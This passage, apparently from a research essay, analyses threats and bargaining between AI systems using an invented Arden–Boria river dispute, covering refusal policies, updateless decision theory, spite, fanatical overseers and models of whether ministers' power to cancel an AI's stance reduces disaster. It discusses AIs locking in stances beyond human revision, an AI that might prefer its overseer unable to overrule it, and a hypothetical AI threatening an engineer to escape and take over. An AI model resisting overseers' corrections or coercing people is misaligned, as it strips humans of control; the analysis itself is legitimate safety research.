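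The softer rule limits human control because it needs a lock on refusals, just as the strict one does. Suppose Arden's AI draws the one-in-16 refusal and the minister overrules it at eleven o'clock. She saves the pumps, but if Boria expects her to do this every time, the AI might as well always yield. With the lock, she would have to let her country lose its pumps because of a random draw. Another of Samin's readers wondered how anyone could follow such a rule openly without being accused of gambling with lives.

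### A threatener that misreads the policy

Suppose Arden never gives in to threats, but Boria's AI predicts that it will. The AI could easily make this mistake, because every target has a reason to look stubborn whether it is or not, so a press release from Arden's government would be weak evidence. Baumann concludes that a rational threatener should change its mind only in proportion to the strength of the evidence that the target is stubborn.

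Araujo and Uhlig found that language models' choices varied but were predictable from the stakes and whether the opponent was a person or an AI. That is encouraging for deterrence, though choices in a game with simple rules are much easier to predict than those in a crisis between two states.

Each such mistake by Boria leads to an attack under the strict policy, but only about one in 16 does under the softer rule. However, the softer rule is harder to recognise from experience. An AI that yields 15 times in 16 has a 52 per cent chance of yielding in ten disputes in a row, which would give it the same record as an AI that always yields. Unless Boria can inspect the code, it may learn the difference only through a war.

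The AI could also make the mistake itself. Hammond and colleagues warn that using AI agents to make deterrent threats removes people from the decision, and give the example of a false alarm in a nuclear submarine's warning system. An AI that never yields to threats could mistake a routine notice for a threat and refuse something it should have accepted, with nobody able to correct it.

### A threatener that committed first

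Refusal can't deter a threat that is already locked in. If Boria's AI bound itself on Monday to carry out a threat and learns of Arden's policy of strict refusal on Tuesday, that policy leads to the attack. The technology that lets Arden bind its AI to refuse can also help Boria bind its own to threaten, as Hammond and colleagues note about commitment in general.

Samin advises treating a rival that can no longer change course the same as one that can. He imagines a stone with "Threat" written on it. An agent that made an exception for stones would have more of them thrown at it, so it should yield to the stone no more often than to anyone else. A reader replied that a driver who sees a boulder rolling towards the car will obviously swerve. But if AIs yield to rivals that can't change course, their rivals have a reason to appear unable to.

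Samin answered that an AI should swerve for a boulder that fell by accident, but not for one that somebody set rolling in the hope that the AI would swerve. The AI would then have to find out why a rival committed itself, and a rival that did so to exploit others would want to hide its reason. Another reader thought companies already do something similar when they use customer service staff who have no authority to offer better terms.

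### A threatener that gains from the harm

The formula for the softer rule works only if attacking leaves the threatener worse off than a fair deal would. Suppose Boria wants to impress its other neighbours and values a reputation for keeping its word at 160 points. An attack then leaves it with −100 + 160 = 60, the same as it would get if Arden gave in, so no rate of refusal can deter it.

Baumann mentions the mafia, whose members may gain respect and authority by carrying out threats. He expects a reputation for cruelty to hurt threateners in most cases, because it puts off future trading partners, but he calls this far from clear. A threatener may also mind conflict less than its victim. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) argues that AIs with sufficiently extreme preferences might think the risk of conflict worth taking.

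Under the usual definition, a demand isn't a threat if the party making it would benefit from carrying out the harm even if this had no effect on the target's behaviour. One of Samin's readers gave the example of a lender who says "pay your mortgage or we'll repossess your house". Repossession is in the lender's interest anyway, so a borrower who treats this as extortion and ignores it will lose the house. Samin agreed. A hardline AI therefore has to know its rival's payoffs quite well. When it doesn't, Samin advises it to refuse by default, which would be harmful if it mistook a demand like the lender's for extortion.

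### A threatener that thinks its demand is fair

Extortion and ordinary bargaining have the same basic payoffs, since in both, one side agrees to something to avoid a worse outcome. Baumann distinguishes them by asking whether an action leaves the other side better or worse off than some default, but he admits that the notion of a default is vague. By his definition, a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency is extortion, though most people have reason to support it.

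Suppose Arden has taken 60 per cent of the river for a century. Arden regards this as the default and Boria's demand for half as an attack, while Boria regards equal shares as the default and thinks Arden has been stealing. When Boria refuses to accept less than half, Arden's AI treats Boria as a country that would rather start a fight than respect an old arrangement, not as a victim resisting extortion. The AI may have its own hardline policy for dealing with such countries.

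Deterrence fails here even if both sides know each other's policies perfectly, because Arden knows that Boria's AI refuses all threats but doesn't consider its own actions a threat.

### Does updateless decision theory help?

Some researchers hope that a better theory of rational choice would remove these difficulties. An agent that follows updateless decision theory sticks to the policy that looked best before it learned what situation it was in. The standard example is a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, a stranger asks the agent for $100 and offers nothing in return. If it lands tails, the stranger gives the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Once the coin has landed heads, the agent can only lose money by paying. But a policy of paying was worth $450 on average before the toss, so an updateless agent pays.

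The same reasoning supports refusing threats. Before anyone threatens it, an AI can see that being the sort of agent that refuses will prevent most threats. If a threat comes anyway, an updateless AI still refuses. It doesn't need to be locked into refusing, because it doesn't want to change its mind, and a rival gains no advantage by moving first.

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, doubts that this would keep powerful AIs out of destructive conflicts. Yudkowsky objected that Soto made updateless agents sound afraid of information. In his view, such an agent never needs to stay ignorant, because learning can't push it into doing anything its earlier self would have regretted. Soto agreed but replied that the hard part is deciding how much an agent's actions should depend on what it learns about its rival. Adapting to Boria's stance can help Arden's AI avoid a crash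 but lets Boria exploit it, while refusing to adapt prevents exploitation but risks a crash. The better choice depends on which rivals the AI expected to meet, and two AIs that started with different expectations may choose policies that lead to a crash.

A participant in the discussion illustrated the dilemma with HawkBot, a program that always holds firm in Chicken. If an agent yields to HawkBot, its rivals will become HawkBots too. If it doesn't yield, it is more or less a HawkBot itself, and two HawkBots playing each other produce the worst outcome in the game.

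DiGiovanni says updatelessness could free an AI from a foolish commitment that it made only because it hadn't thought of a fairer one. But if two updateless AIs both refuse to let the other's demand influence them, they are in effect choosing simultaneously, and each has a reason to hold firm if it expects the other to yield. The advice to commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones works if the rival does the same, or if it adjusts to whatever the AI has chosen. DiGiovanni asks why anyone should be confident that the rival will adjust when the AI itself refuses to.

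A critic made a similar point under Samin's post, arguing that targets want to refuse regardless of what threateners do, so that threateners will give up, while threateners want to threaten regardless of what targets do, so that targets will give in. Targets might have an advantage, for example because they can cooperate against threateners, but the critic thought other factors could favour threateners. Another participant asked for a formal version of the theory from which Samin's results would follow, and someone recalled Yudkowsky saying about a year earlier that this was an open problem.

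One proposed compromise is for an AI to take account of everything it works out by thinking, while staying updateless about what it observes. This would remove the incentive to stop thinking early that makes commitment races so dangerous. Soto replied that some AIs might still see an advantage in breaking this convention, especially if they made their commitments early. He also questioned whether greater intelligence would solve the problem. Becoming smarter helps an AI beat a human at Go, but not an equally improved copy of itself. Bargaining may be more like playing against the copy, since smarter AIs would find new ways both to cooperate and to grab a larger share.

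Soto and DiGiovanni seem to have the stronger argument. Updatelessness gives an AI a good reason to refuse threats, and a rival that foresees the refusal and cares about it gains nothing by committing first. But updatelessness doesn't stop a rival that has misjudged the AI or that benefits from the attack itself, and it doesn't give two AIs a common standard of fairness.

### Two hardline AIs with different standards

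If Arden's and Boria's AIs both follow the strict policy, a disagreement about fairness is enough to start a war, as with Arden's claim to 66.7 per cent of the river and Boria's claim to 50. The softer rule makes war much less likely. If Arden holds out for 66.7, it gains 16.7 points over what Boria considers fair and risks losing 150, so Boria needs to refuse only about one time in ten. If Boria holds out instead, Arden needs to refuse about one time in nine. But if the two countries renegotiate every year at a 10 per cent risk of war, war is more likely than not within seven years.

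Such AIs could reduce the risk by learning to agree on what is fair. In a story by Yudkowsky that Samin quotes, children playing repeated ultimatum games reject fewer offers as they come to share an idea of fairness. A reader asked whether an AI that softened its standards after many rejections would become exploitable again. The reader added that never softening them could do almost as much harm as never giving in, because real disputes are far more complicated than splitting a sum of money. Samin answered that a mature agent dealing with true strangers probably shouldn't adjust its standards, and certainly not towards a lopsided split.

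An earlier proposal by Yudkowsky, which DiGiovanni discusses, doesn't leave war to chance. Each side agrees to accept outcomes that are less and less fair to itself, as long as each step also leaves the other side worse off. Starting from 100 points each, an AI might accept 98 for itself and 99 for its rival, then 96 and 98. Unless their ideas of fairness differ wildly, the two sides reach a deal that wastes a little value but is better than fighting, and neither gains by exaggerating what it thinks is fair.

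DiGiovanni agrees that this procedure would avoid conflict between two AIs that both adopted it, but doubts that both would. He imagines a misaligned AI called Clippy that is confident its well-meaning rival, Friendly, will back down. Clippy worries that Friendly would ask for more if the procedure made bargaining safe, so it declines to take part. Friendly could promise not to ask for more, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had declined, which is harder than proving an ordinary commitment.

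The case for never yielding is strongest against plain extortion, where the threatener can read the AI's policy, would lose by attacking, and knows that its demand is a threat. DiGiovanni expects aggressive demands to be the exception among AIs, because more agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one. But when two AIs sincerely disagree about what is fair, a strict refusal to yield adds another incompatible commitment, and locking it in prevents the overseers from resolving the conflict.

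## Which stance leads to less suffering?

Arden's AI threatened Boria's pumping stations because Boria depends on them. A threatener has the most leverage when it threatens what its target most wants to avoid, so the target's values determine what harm results if the threat is carried out. If an AI cares above all about preventing suffering, its rivals can pressure it by threatening to cause suffering, even if they have no interest in suffering for its own sake.

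Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* treats threats as an s-risk that agents cause by choosing to extort someone or escalate a conflict. The victims may have no part in the dispute. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* describes the deliberate creation of suffering during conflict between advanced AIs as the main concern of the Center on Long-Term Risk.

An AI with good values could therefore be dangerous in a way that an indifferent one isn't. Kokotajlo remarks in *The Commitment Races problem* that if an AI that shared human values got into fights with agents that had other values, people would wish they had instead built a paperclip maximizer, a standard thought experiment about an AI that wants only to make paperclips. It might kill everyone, but nobody could influence it by torturing people, because it wouldn't care.

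Kokotajlo makes this remark in passing, and it is a weak argument for building indifferent AIs. A paperclip maximizer could still threaten to cause suffering if others cared about it. Caring about suffering is also somewhat safer when many others do too. Baumann points out that when many powerful agents share a value, they may jointly retaliate against anyone who threatens it, and the threatener may hold that value too. Most people dislike human suffering, so a threat to cause it would make more enemies than a threat against creatures whose suffering few powerful agents care about.

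### Counting executed threats

To compare a side that yields with one that refuses, multiply three quantities:

expected harm = threats made × share carried out × harm done by each

Refusing to give in is meant to deter threats, while yielding reduces the share of threats that are carried out. A side whose overseers can back down, and usually do, resembles one that yields, while a side locked into a hardline policy always refuses.

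Take an invented example. A side that yields receives 100 threats, and threateners carry out 5 per cent of them. A side that refuses sees every threat carried out. If each executed threat does the same harm, yielding leads to five harmful acts, so refusing does less harm only if it cuts the number of threats below five. It has to reduce them more than twentyfold. The result depends heavily on the invented percentages:

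| Carried out if the target yields | Carried out if the target refuses | Refusal must cut threats by more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 100-fold |
| 5% | 100% | 20-fold |
| 5% | 50% | 10-fold |
| 20% | 100% | 5-fold |

Yielding might not prevent every attack. An offer to comply could arrive too late, or the threatener could suspect that the target is only pretending to comply. Baumann also considers a "threat auction", in which several extortionists outbid one another with larger threats against a target that can't satisfy them all. He tentatively doubts that such auctions would work well, because a target facing that many demands has more reason to refuse them all. Refusing, meanwhile, won't always lead to an attack, because some threats will be bluffs that the threatener drops once they fail.

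The harm done by each threat may differ too. A threatener facing a stubborn target might try something worse in the hope of breaking its resolve. If threats against the refuser were three times as harmful, refusal would have to cut their number sixtyfold. Baumann adds that if making threats is itself costly, threateners may make their threats and demands bigger. (In Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, the remedy is to give an AI a decoy goal, so that an executed threat does little real damage.)

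Averages can also mislead when the concern is s-risk. Suppose one threat in a thousand would cause nearly all the suffering. A policy that deterred the other 999 would seem very successful but barely reduce the total. To prevent most of the suffering, refusal must deter the worst threatener, who may be the hardest to deter.

Nobody has measured these rates for conflicts between powerful AI systems. Taylor writes that researchers can't yet simulate such high-stakes situations well enough to check whether their tests predict what an AI would do in them, and may never be able to. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a brief report on initial tests of whether models are willing to make commitments at all, which is much less than measuring how often AIs would carry out threats against a target that yields. The twentyfold figure therefore shows how strongly refusal might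 need to deter threats, but not whether it would deter them that strongly.

### What a concession leads to

Counting only executed threats leaves out the harm a threatener may do with what it wins from concessions. In Baumann's example of terrorists who demand a ransom for a journalist, paying makes the terrorists more powerful, which is bad in itself.

Suppose an executed threat does 100 units of harm, and each concession lets the threatener do 5. The five threats executed against the side that yields then do 500 units of harm, and its 95 concessions lead to another 475. Refusal now has to reduce the number of threats only about tenfold to do less harm than yielding. If a concession led to as much harm as an executed threat, refusing would be better as long as it deterred any threats.

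Successful threats also encourage more threats. If each success prompted half a new threat on average, the original 100 threats would grow to about 190, and threateners would carry out between nine and ten of them. Refusing would then do less harm if it reduced the original 100 to nine. If each success prompted more than about 1.05 new threats, the number of threats would keep growing until the target had nothing left to give or changed its policy.

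Some of this harm falls on other people. Baumann compares resistance to extortion to a public good: everyone benefits when threats stop working, but each target would prefer that somebody else do the resisting. He says all the major Western powers signed a G8 commitment not to pay ransoms to terrorists, but only the United States and Britain have stuck to it. When a government pays, it may save its own citizen and put citizens of other countries at greater risk. Counting only one side's losses therefore makes yielding look better than it is. But when an AI refuses to yield to a threat against bystanders, the bystanders suffer for a policy they may never have agreed to.

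### Punishment that never ends

An attack on a pumping station is over quickly, but other punishments can go on for years. Suppose Arden's AI has locked itself into jamming Boria's pumps until Boria accepts its demand, and Boria's AI has locked itself into jamming Arden's until Arden withdraws it. A new canal then gives both countries all the water they need. Neither government cares about the quarrel any more, but the jamming continues because neither condition for ending it has been met.

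The total harm from carrying out such a threat is the harm per year multiplied by the number of years it lasts. If people could stop the jamming after one year but a lock would keep it going for fifty, the lock would make each executed threat fifty times as harmful. In the invented example, this increase would outweigh a twentyfold cut in threats. Being able to end a punishment could therefore matter more than being able to prevent one, especially between AIs that might not tire or die.

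Some AIs may refuse to back down even if they never committed themselves to fighting. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* describes "unforgivingness", a preference for punishing an opponent indefinitely over accepting any settlement except one's favourite. Two unforgiving AIs that favour different settlements would act as though they had made incompatible commitments. An AI might welcome being released from a foolish commitment, but an unforgiving AI would want to keep fighting. The fighting would stop only if the overseers of both AIs overrode what their AIs wanted.

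### When a rival wants its opponent to suffer

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023) defines spite as a preference, at least under some conditions, for frustrating what others want as an end in itself. This includes vengefulness, which is spite towards those who seem to have done wrong. An AI that punishes only to deter future offences isn't spiteful, though an outside observer may find it hard to tell the difference.

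Spite weakens deterrence because the opponent's losses in a fight partly make up for one's own. Suppose, in the river example, that Boria's AI subtracts half a point from its own score for every point that Arden gets. An even split is then worth 25 to Boria, winning 60 per cent of the river is worth 40, and a clash is worth −50. Compared with an even split, Boria gains 15 by winning and loses 75 by fighting, so Arden has to refuse more than one time in six to deter it, up from one time in 16 without spite.

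If Boria subtracts a full point, it values a clash as much as an even split and risks nothing by making the threat. If it subtracts 1.2 points, it prefers the clash even to winning. Arden can't prevent a clash with such an opponent by refusing or yielding, and can only try to defend itself. Clifton thinks such extremes are quite unlikely, but milder versions still make conflict more likely by shrinking the range of deals that an agent prefers to fighting.

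An AI could become spiteful by accident. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* suggests that developers might produce spite by ranking AIs against one another, since an AI can improve its rank by harming the others. An AI that imitates people might also copy their taste for revenge, which doesn't always make sense as deterrence, according to a psychological review the post cites. And the threat of a harsh punishment might deter every offence during training, so that no AI ever has to carry it out. Training would then never correct the policy for being too harsh, and the AI would inflict the punishment at the first real offence.

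Spite can even be useful to an AI in bargaining, because a rival that expects it to fight may give it a better deal. This is a problem for the hardline approach, because the traits that make an AI's refusal believable could also make the AI crueller once a conflict starts. Taylor lists as an open question whether training a model to resist exploitation makes it more inclined to impose large punishments. If it does, a hardline AI could receive fewer threats and still cause more suffering.

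Making an AI less spiteful carries the opposite risk, that rivals will offer it worse deals. The Center on Long-Term Risk's researchers expect this effect to be fairly small, because rivals may not know how spiteful the AI is or may have already made their own commitments. They consider efforts to reduce spite only moderately more likely to help than to harm, but they see a reason to try because an AI's preferences may last even if its developers fail to give it good goals overall. The center's *Model Persona Research Agenda* warns that a powerful AI with malicious traits such as sadism or spite could produce outcomes significantly worse than the destruction of everything valuable. If an AI does turn out badly, the agenda favors one that is indifferent to people over one that is malicious.

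### Overseers who don't want to back down

The case for human retreat assumes that overseers would rather back down than let both sides suffer, but some people would not. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026) describes fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means necessary. The essay lists such fanaticism among the main causes of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, but notes that the death tolls are uncertain and that some of its classifications are debatable.

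Fanatics often treat a holy site or the purity of a doctrine as a sacred value, which they won't trade for anything. If two sides hold incompatible sacred values, there may be no deal that both would accept. Imperial Japan's government arguably treated refusing to surrender as a sacred value. It fought on after losing its navy and air force, and gave up only after the second atomic bomb. Some Japanese soldiers held out for decades after the war ended.

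Yielding to a fanatic may not help much either. The essay argues that fanatics' threats are more believable than their promises, because they think their enemies deserve punishment. It gives the example of Finland, which went to war with the Soviet Union in 1939 partly because it couldn't trust the Soviets not to demand more territory after a first concession. So with a fanatic, refusing deters fewer threats and yielding prevents fewer attacks.

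The harm from each attack may also be greater. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* distinguishes sadists, who enjoy inflicting suffering, from fanatics, who may believe it is morally good to inflict extreme suffering on wrongdoers. An ordinary extortionist uses the victims' suffering only to get something and has no reason to prolong it once the dispute is over, whereas a fanatic might want it to continue forever.

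The 2026 essay reports a survey meant to measure how common such attitudes are. The researchers questioned 3,082 adults in six countries and analysed the answers of the 1,084 who met their criteria. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14 per cent agreed that if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish evil people for ever. These respondents also chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, the figure was 19 to 25 per cent.

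The essay warns against taking these numbers at face value because the questions were abstract, many people gave inconsistent answers, and the online samples didn't represent the countries' populations. Agreeing with a statement in a survey is also very different from building a hell. Still, the results make it harder to assume that whoever controls a powerful AI will be horrified by extreme punishment.

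An AI that does what its overseer wants doesn't solve this problem, and may make it worse. According to the essay, an AI aligned with Stalin probably wouldn't bring about utopia. Following what the overseer would want after careful reflection might not help either, because many fanatics would rather become more devout than more open-minded.

If people can revise an AI's stance, they may also be able to make it harsher. Suppose Arden's first government builds an AI that never attacks hospitals and stops every punishment after a month. A fanatical minister later takes office and removes both limits. Locking the AI's stance would have prevented suffering here. A safer design would let overseers lower demands and cancel punishments but not raise demands or add punishments. This restriction protects people only if it is locked in before the fanatics take power, and it does nothing about fanatics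 who build their own AI.

### Same forecast, different choice

People can agree about these facts and still choose different stances, because they disagree about what would be worst. In a speculative example of Baumann's, an AI asks an engineer to connect it to the internet so that it can take over the world. It threatens that if he refuses, it will look for another way out and kill him if it finds one. For someone who mainly fears losing control to AI, almost no threat could justify complying, because complying would bring about the catastrophe they fear.

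Suppose the AI threatens to torture millions of people instead. Someone who gives suffering special weight might think a takeover without torture would be less bad than the risk of a takeover with torture. That is a reason to consider complying, but not a conclusive one. Baumann doubts that the AI could credibly commit to its threat, because it would have no reason to carry out the torture after taking over. Complying would also give the AI the power to torture people later for some other reason.

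The same disagreement can arise over many smaller threats. Suppose two advisers to Arden's government accept the same forecast. If Arden yields, it will receive 100 threats, make 95 concessions and suffer five attacks. If it refuses, it will receive ten threats and suffer ten attacks, but concede nothing. One adviser wants to minimise suffering and recommends yielding, because five attacks are better than ten. The other recommends refusing, fearing that 95 concessions could gradually leave Arden with little control over its future.

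Refusing leads to five extra attacks but avoids 95 concessions, or 19 for each extra attack. Someone should therefore yield only if they would make more than 19 concessions to prevent one attack. New evidence could lead the advisers to agree. If refusal turned out to deter all but four threats, both would recommend it. The adviser who cares only about suffering should also switch to refusing if each concession led to more than a nineteenth as much suffering as an attack.

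## Does the power to retreat lower the risk once rivals expect it?

Arden's two advisers took the number of threats under each policy as given, but rivals choose how many threats to make based on what they expect Arden to do. If Boria's AI expects a minister to step in whenever a dispute turns dangerous, it has less reason to avoid a clash and may demand more. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, using models in which negotiators can sometimes back out of their commitments.

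### Three ways to model backing down

The economist Vincent Crawford turned Schelling's ideas about commitment into a formal model in 1982. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, describes the model and proves its main results in a simpler version. Two negotiators demand shares of a pie at the same time. If their demands add up to more than the pie, each privately learns her penalty for backing down, then either sticks to her demand or accepts the other's offer. If both stick, neither gets anything. The penalty is either zero or more than the value of the whole pie, so a negotiator who draws the high penalty never backs down.

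In Crawford's model, impasse is harder to avoid when people can usually back down. When backing down is likely to carry a high cost, there is usually an equilibrium without impasse. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies that nobody would gain by changing alone.) When a high cost is unlikely enough, every equilibrium carries some risk of impasse. In Dutta's version, this happens whenever each negotiator's chance of drawing the high cost is below one half.

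Suppose that chance is one in five, and Arden and Boria are both about to ask for half the river. Arden considers asking for 60 per cent instead:

- 16 per cent of the time, only Arden is stuck. Boria gives way and Arden gets 60.
- 16 per cent of the time, only Boria is stuck. Arden gives way and gets 50.
- 64 per cent of the time, neither is stuck. Both give way, and Arden gets 55 after they split the difference.
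- 4 per cent of the time, both are stuck and get nothing.

Arden averages 52.8, more than the 50 it would get by asking for half. Boria can reason the same way, so an even split doesn't last. In an earlier draft, Dutta (2011) works out an equilibrium in which each side demands (1 + *h*)/2 of the pie, where *h* is the chance of a high cost. When *h* is one in five, both demand 60 per cent, they reach an impasse 4 per cent of the time, and each averages 48.

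Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a bleaker result in 2008. In their model, when negotiators make incompatible demands, chance rather than choice determines whether each one sticks or gives way, and the odds don't depend on how much they demanded. A bigger demand therefore carries no extra risk, so both sides demand everything. If each commitment holds with probability *h*, both get nothing with probability *h*².

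Dutta thinks this assumption leads to impasse too easily. A high penalty might force a politician to stick to her demand, but it's unclear what would force her to give way at a fixed rate whatever her opponent did. If she saw her opponent retreating, she would rather hold firm.

Muthoo (1996), in *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, also lets negotiators revoke a commitment at a cost, but finds a single equilibrium, in which a side's share rises with its own marginal cost of revoking. For example, a union leader who would lose his job for accepting less than he promised is in a stronger position than one whose members wouldn't mind. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, explains that in this model both sides know the costs of revoking from the start, the cost rises with the size of the concession, and the outcome is efficient.

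Suppose, in Dutta's own version, that each side loses a fixed number of points for every point by which it falls short of its demand. If that penalty is 3 points for Arden and 1 for Boria, Arden gets between 60 and 80 per cent of the river. If Boria's penalty were close to zero, Boria would get at most about 25 per cent. Neither side gains by asking for too much, because a very large demand leaves the other side so little that it would rather have no deal than concede.

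The models' predictions about impasse differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about what negotiators know. In Muthoo's model, everyone can work out in advance who would give way, so commitments affect only how much each side gets. In Crawford's, each side can hope that the other will be the one able to retreat.

Dutta's 2011 paper covers a case in between, where the losses from backing down are uncertain when the two sides make their demands but almost public before either has to concede. His example is the activist Anna Hazare, who clashed with the Indian government over an anti-corruption bill. Nobody knew at first which way public opinion would go. When Hazare gained enormous support, everyone could see that he had more to lose by backing down, and the government gave way. If these losses can take any value over a wide range, Dutta finds that impasse disappears when both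 sides face the same loss, or when their losses are independent and high losses are likely enough. Here again, a larger demand makes the other side less willing to concede.

A retreat can also come late. In a later model from *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments wear off at random. The two sides start with incompatible offers and wait until one commitment lapses. When commitments wear off faster, the final terms are more equal. If Arden and Boria were jamming each other's pumps while they waited, most of the harm would occur before either side backed down.

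### Two ministers who might step in

This example uses invented numbers to show how the prospect of rescue could affect two AIs with human overseers. The AIs of two countries, Arden and Boria, divide 100 points, and each can either fix a demand of 60 or stay flexible. If both stay flexible, each gets 50. If only one fixes its demand, it gets 60 and the other gets 40. If both fix their demands, they clash, and each country's minister independently cancels her AI's demand with probability *q*. If only one minister cancels, her side gets 40 and the other gets 60. If both cancel, each side gets 50. If neither does, both AIs carry out their threats and each side gets −150.

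Suppose first that each AI fixes its demand half the time, regardless of how likely the ministers are to cancel. The AIs then clash a quarter of the time, and the probability of disaster is 0.25(1 − *q*)², where *q* is the probability that each minister cancels. Without ministers, disaster would happen 25 per cent of the time. With ministers who each cancel nine times in ten, it would happen 0.25 per cent of the time, so the power to retreat makes disaster a hundred times less likely.

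Now suppose the AIs know *q* and choose their demands accordingly:

1. A clash ends in disaster with probability (1 − *q*)². Otherwise the two sides share 100 points, and since their positions are identical, each can expect 50. Disaster is 200 points worse than that, so a clash is worth 50 − 200(1 − *q*)² to each side.
2. If Boria fixes with probability *x*, Arden expects 60(1 − *x*) + *x*[50 − 200(1 − *q*)²] from fixing and 50(1 − *x*) + 40*x* from staying flexible.
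3. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 10 − 200*x*(1 − *q*)².
4. Arden is indifferent when this equals zero, which gives *x* = 0.05/(1 − *q*)². The same goes for Boria, so in the symmetric equilibrium both fix at this rate. If the formula gives more than 1, fixing is always better and both AIs do it every time.
5. Disaster requires both AIs to fix and both ministers to fail, so its probability is *x*²(1 − *q*)².

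| Chance that each minister cancels | Disaster if each AI fixes half the time | How often each AI fixes in equilibrium | Disaster in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 5% | 0.25% |
| 0.5 | 6.25% | 20% | 1% |
| 0.78 | 1.2% | 100% | 4.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.25% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.95 | 0.06% | 100% | 0.25% |
| 0.99 | 0.0025% | 100% | 0.01% |

Without rescue, each AI fixes its demand only one time in 20, because a clash would be ruinous. If each minister cancels half the time, a clash is only a quarter as likely to end in disaster, so each AI fixes its demand four times as often. Clashes become 16 times as common, and the risk of disaster quadruples. The risk peaks at 5 per cent, when each minister cancels just under 78 per cent of the time. By then both AIs always fix their demands and can't do so more often, so more frequent cancelling lowers the risk. But the risk doesn't fall below its original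 level until each minister cancels more than 95 per cent of the time.

Each country's average result follows the same pattern: 49.5 without rescue, 40 at the peak and 49.98 when *q* is 0.99. At the peak, each country does as badly on average as if it always gave in to a fixed rival.

When retreat is nearly certain, commitments hardly matter. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* finds that as both sides' power to commit shrinks towards zero, outcomes approach a generalised version of the Nash bargaining solution. The danger arises at intermediate levels of reliability, when retreat is likely enough to encourage bold demands but not likely enough to resolve the clashes that result.

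The ministers have to be more reliable when the disaster is worse. If disaster were 2,000 points worse than an even split instead of 200, each AI would fix only one time in 200 without rescue, and the probability of disaster would be 0.0025 per cent. With rescue, the risk would peak at 0.5 per cent, and rescue would be an improvement only if each minister cancelled more than 99.5 per cent of the time.

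The figures also depend on the two ministers failing independently. On the original payoffs, rescue reduces the risk only if both ministers fail in fewer than one in 400 clashes. If the two always failed together, each would have to succeed more than 99.75 per cent of the time.

Rescue might make demands larger as well as more frequent. If the AIs could fix a demand of 90 instead of 60, the same calculation gives a 4 per cent chance of disaster without rescue and a peak of 20 per cent with it. The Center on Long-Term Risk has a similar worry, which it calls moral hazard, about agreements that make conflict less destructive. It suggests that agents who expect such an agreement to limit the damage may start with higher demands.

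Some equilibria avoid disaster. If Arden always fixes its demand and Boria always stays flexible, they settle at 60–40 every time and neither gains by changing. The same holds with the roles reversed. But the AIs would need some way to decide which side gets the 60, which is what they are fighting about. These equilibria also disappear when rescue is reliable enough. Once *q* is above about 0.78, a clash is worth more than 40 to Boria, so its AI fixes its demand too.

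Having more parties may make agreement harder. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* studies negotiators who declare in advance that they will vote against any offer below some threshold, when nobody knows whether those declarations will bind. If everyone has to agree, inefficient equilibria always exist, and efficient ones exist only if there are few enough negotiators and the declarations are likely enough to bind. Under majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient.

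### What if the ministers are bargaining too?

The illustration assumes that ministers cancel at a fixed rate, much like the assumption Dutta criticises in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model. A minister might instead consider what the other minister is likely to do. Suppose Boria's minister cancels with probability *q*. Arden's minister then expects 40 + 10*q* if she cancels and 210*q* − 150 if she holds firm, so holding firm is better when *q* is above 0.95.

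An arrangement in which both ministers cancel 99 per cent of the time is therefore unstable. If Arden's minister expects Boria's to cancel that often, she should hold firm and take the 60 points, and Boria's minister can reason the same way. The ministers are playing the same game of Chicken that their AIs would play without them. In its symmetric equilibrium, each minister cancels 95 per cent of the time, so a clash ends in disaster 0.25 per cent of the time.

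The AIs can foresee this too. A clash is now worth 49.5 to each side, so they always fix their demands and leave the ministers to resolve the clash. Disaster then happens 0.25 per cent of the time overall, the same as if there were no ministers. If the ministers calculate the way the AIs do, adding them only means that they play Chicken instead of the AIs. With these numbers, the ministers reduce the risk only if they are more willing to retreat than is best for their own country.

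### When only one side will back down

Suppose Boria's AI has a locked-in stance and everyone knows that Arden's minister will always cancel. Boria's AI fixes its demand. Whether Arden's AI concedes at once or leaves the decision to the minister, the result is peace at 60–40.

This holds even if Arden's minister isn't completely reliable. If she cancels in more than about 90 per cent of clashes, Boria does better by fixing its demand, whatever Arden's AI does. Arden's AI then stays flexible, because a clash would bring it at most 40 points and might bring ruin. In this equilibrium the AIs never clash, so the minister never has to act. One-sided retreat is therefore very safe in this illustration, but it leaves Arden 10 points worse off in every dispute.

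Arden's loss could be much larger in practice. The illustration allows Boria to demand only 60, but Boria could demand 99 from an opponent that is certain to retreat. In Dutta's linear version, a penalty for retreating gives some protection. If Boria's penalty is 3 points for each point it concedes, Arden gets at most about a quarter of the river when its own penalty is near zero, but between 20 and 40 per cent when its penalty is 1 point. A minister who would face angry voters after a concession might therefore get a better offer than one who wouldn't.

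*Factors of extortion scenarios* reaches a similar conclusion about threats, which is that a side gains if it has more ways of committing itself. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) cites some experimental support for this, a 2001 study by Fershtman and Gneezy in which people bargained through delegates. Sending a delegate helped the side that did so, as long as the other side could see the delegate's incentives. An AI negotiator is a kind of delegate, and much of this advantage could disappear if the other side knew that the AI's overseer would overrule it.

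An AI that understands all this may not want a revisable stance, because such a stance could invite rivals to demand more, like the escape clause in the Center on Long-Term Risk's example. The illustration shows how strong the incentive to lock in could be. Suppose that each AI first decides whether to let its minister cancel, and that a minister who can cancel does so 99 per cent of the time. The table gives each side's average result, with Arden's first, and assumes that the AIs reach the symmetric equilibrium when both make the same choice.

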